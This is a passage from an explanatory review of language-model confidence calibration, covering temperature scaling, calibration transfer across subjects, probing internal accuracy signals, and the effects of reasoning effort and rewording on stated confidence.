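If two possible answers have scores of 4 and 0, the first has a probability of 98% at T = 1 and 88% at T = 2. Developers choose the T that best fits a set of labeled examples.

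On undistorted images this worked well, but the benefit shrank as the images changed. Across all the distorted versions of CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs, these were the calibration errors:

| Method | Median ECE | Upper quartile of ECE |
|---|---|---|
| One network, uncorrected | 0.127 | 0.288 |
| One network, temperature scaling | 0.049 | 0.180 |
| Ten networks, averaged | 0.037 | 0.110 |

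On the advertising data, temperature scaling left calibration slightly worse than no correction did. *Beyond Post-Hoc Temperature Scaling* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) likewise argues that a temperature fitted to a language model on one subject tends not to suit another.

The worked example shows why a single temperature can't repair a boundary error. The model needs to be more confident inside the rule's boundary and less confident outside it, but a higher temperature lowers confidence in every answer, and a lower one does the opposite. Fitting the temperature on the pooled cases would leave the model's confidence unchanged.

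#### From mathematics to other subjects

Three of the 2026 studies measured how well language models' calibration carries over from one setting to another. Finlay and colleagues tested transfer from mathematics to science and factual questions, and Li and colleagues tested it from mathematics to programming and factual questions. Zollo and colleagues tested it between languages and between question sets on similar subjects.

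| Method and model | ECE on the original kind of data | ECE after the shift |
|---|---|---|
| CALIBER, 30 billion parameters | 0.022 (mathematics) | 0.025 (science), 0.111 (trivia), 0.399 (obscure facts) |
| Confidence before answering, 7 billion | 0.10 (mathematics) | 0.16 (programming), 0.26 (factual) |
| Confidence before answering, 3 billion | 0.09 (mathematics) | 0.28 (programming), 0.14 (factual) |
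| Confidence before answering, 1.5 billion | 0.09 (mathematics) | 0.09 (programming), 0.09 (factual) |
| Binary agreement, average of several models | 0.046 (mathematics), 0.119 (factual) | 0.095 (other mathematics set), 0.157 (other factual set), 0.076 (other languages) |

CALIBER has the model state its confidence twice. Before reasoning, the model estimates how often it would solve the problem, and training compares this estimate with its success rate over several attempts. After answering, it estimates whether that answer is right, and training compares this estimate with the outcome. When Finlay and colleagues swapped the two training targets, the larger model's expected calibration error (ECE) on science questions rose from 0.025 to 0.143.

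Even so, confidence fell by much less than accuracy on the most distant questions. The larger CALIBER model's accuracy dropped from 82% on mathematics to 5% on obscure facts. The published figures imply that its average confidence dropped from roughly 82% to between 35% and 45%, so it was still badly overconfident. The same model trained only for correct answers was far more overconfident, with an ECE of 0.942 that implies nearly complete confidence in answers that were almost all wrong.

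Li and colleagues had models state their confidence before writing anything else. This greatly reduced calibration error in most cases. For example, the 7-billion-parameter model's error on factual questions fell from 0.58 to 0.26. The 3-billion-parameter model hardly improved on programming, where its error had been 0.30 before training.

To set up its confidence estimate, binary agreement has the model answer each practice question twice and records whether the answers match. One pair of answers is weak evidence, but many pairs show how a feature of a single answer, such as the model's internal activity, relates to the chance of repeating that answer. After setup, the model needs to answer each question only once. After the shifts, binary agreement did better on average than both word probabilities and stated confidence. A simpler version based only on word probabilities did worse than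 the uncorrected probabilities when the mathematics set changed (an ECE of 0.140 against 0.101).

#### Why a new subject is a weaker test

In all these studies, the shift changes how the questions look but doesn't necessarily make any rule fail. A blurred photograph of a dog still shows a dog, and an addition problem has the same answer in Indonesian as in English. These are unfamiliar cases inside a rule's range, whereas a typical case outside it looks familiar. A model could learn to lower its confidence whenever a question is in another language and still be 80% sure of its straight-line answer for a doubling of carbon dioxide.

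Another result from Li and colleagues shows that confidence can mistakenly fall on unfamiliar questions that the model can usually answer. They trained a small network on mathematics problems alone to predict, from the 7-billion-parameter model's internal activity, whether the model would solve a problem. The predictor's ECE was 0.12 on mathematics but 0.71 on programming, although the model solved 77% of the programming problems. An error that large is possible only if the predictor was severely underconfident, with an average confidence of roughly 5%.

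Changing the subject also changes several other things at once. SimpleQA asks for facts that a small model may never have learned, so low accuracy there reflects missing knowledge more than misapplied rules. Its questions have no default answer to look for and no matched versions that the model answers correctly. If a model is poorly calibrated after such a shift, that is a reason to distrust its confidence at a rule's boundary too. But good calibration doesn't establish that its confidence will fall when a single condition fails within a familiar subject.

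### Confidence signals inside the model

A model's stated confidence might be poor because the model has no information about its likely accuracy, or because it has that information but the information doesn't affect the number it states. Miao and Ungar (2026), in *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, used probes to look for this information in three families of models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. Probes are the simple classifiers that other researchers have used to look for signs that a problem is unsolvable.

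The researchers had each model answer a question 50 times to find its actual success rate, then looked for a direction in its internal activity that tracked this rate. In Qwen2.5-7B, position along the best direction had a 0.80 correlation with accuracy. Another direction tracked the confidence the model stated when asked to rate itself without answering.

To compare two directions a and b, Miao and Ungar used *cosine similarity*:

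cosine similarity = (a · b) / (|a| × |b|)

It is 1 for identical directions, 0 for perpendicular ones and −1 for opposite ones. The two probes' directions had a similarity below 0.04 in every layer, so the model seems to represent how accurate it is separately from how confident it says it is. (Perpendicular directions can still carry related signals if activity tends to rise along both together.)

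Miao and Ungar then computed the directions another way, subtracting average activity on low-confidence or low-accuracy questions from average activity on high-confidence or high-accuracy ones. When the model only rated its confidence, the similarity between the confidence and accuracy directions reached +0.26. When the prompt asked it to solve the problem and rate its confidence together, the similarity was negative in every layer and reached −0.63.

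Miao and Ungar call this "reasoning contamination". That name may be misleading, because they recorded the activity at the end of the prompt, before the model had written any reasoning. Asking the model to do both tasks was apparently enough to produce the effect. The two extreme values also come from different layers and describe the geometry of the activity, so they don't mean that the model stated lower confidence whenever it was more likely to be right.

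In contrast, *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models* (2026) found that the confidence models stated after answering was usually somewhat better calibrated than the confidence they stated beforehand, especially in mathematics. A boundary test should therefore collect confidence both in a separate run and after the answer, until someone has compared the two methods on matched pairs.

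The internal accuracy signal can still be used to correct stated confidence. Adding the confidence direction to a model's activations changed the confidence it stated, and could move Mistral-7B's average on mathematics problems anywhere from 23% to 99%. Miao and Ungar used this to push stated confidence toward the probe's estimate of accuracy, which reduced calibration error by a factor of four to seven. It is unknown whether the probe's estimate would fall at a rule's boundary, and the failure of Li and colleagues' predictor on programming is a reason not to assume it would.

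#### More reasoning

*Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence* (2025) found that reasoning models state their confidence more accurately than other models. But a model that misapplies a rule may make the same mistake however long it reasons. *Reasoning about Uncertainty* (2025) looked separately at questions that models got wrong at every level of reasoning effort, and found that more reasoning made them more confident in their wrong answers. Going from low to high effort raised calibration error by 7 points for o3-mini and 2 points for a Claude model.

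In *Language Models Steer on Injected Uncertainty Tokens* (2026), four models reported their confidence as they worked through each problem, and it also rarely fell at the step where a solution went wrong. The models did respond when the experimenters inserted low confidence figures. A model might therefore respond to stated doubt about a formula but seldom state such doubt itself when it uses the formula.

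### Steady under rewording, and under changes of meaning

A confidence estimate should stay the same when only the wording changes. In *Calibration Is Not Enough*, Xia, Ulmer and colleagues (2026) tested ten ways of estimating confidence on 11 language models, using factual questions. Most produced steady estimates when the prompt was reworded or when an answer said the same thing in different words. But they also produced similar estimates for answers with different meanings, even though usually at most one of those answers would be right.

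The usual scores can look respectable even when an estimator gives right and wrong answers to the same question the same confidence. Xia and colleagues simulated questions whose chance of being answered correctly ranged evenly from 0 to 1, and an estimator that reported this chance as its confidence, without using the answer itself. It had an expected calibration error of 0.01, a Brier score of 0.17 and an area under the ROC curve of 0.83.

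These results don't directly predict what happens at a boundary, because they come from changing the answer to a question rather than a condition in it. They do show that steady confidence under rewording is not clearly a strength by itself. The two versions in a matched pair may differ by a single number or word, and an estimator that treats every small edit as a rewording will give both the same confidence. A boundary test could include a harmless edit of each problem where the rule holds, as MATH-Perturb does for accuracy, and compare the change in confidence after that edit with the change when the rule fails.
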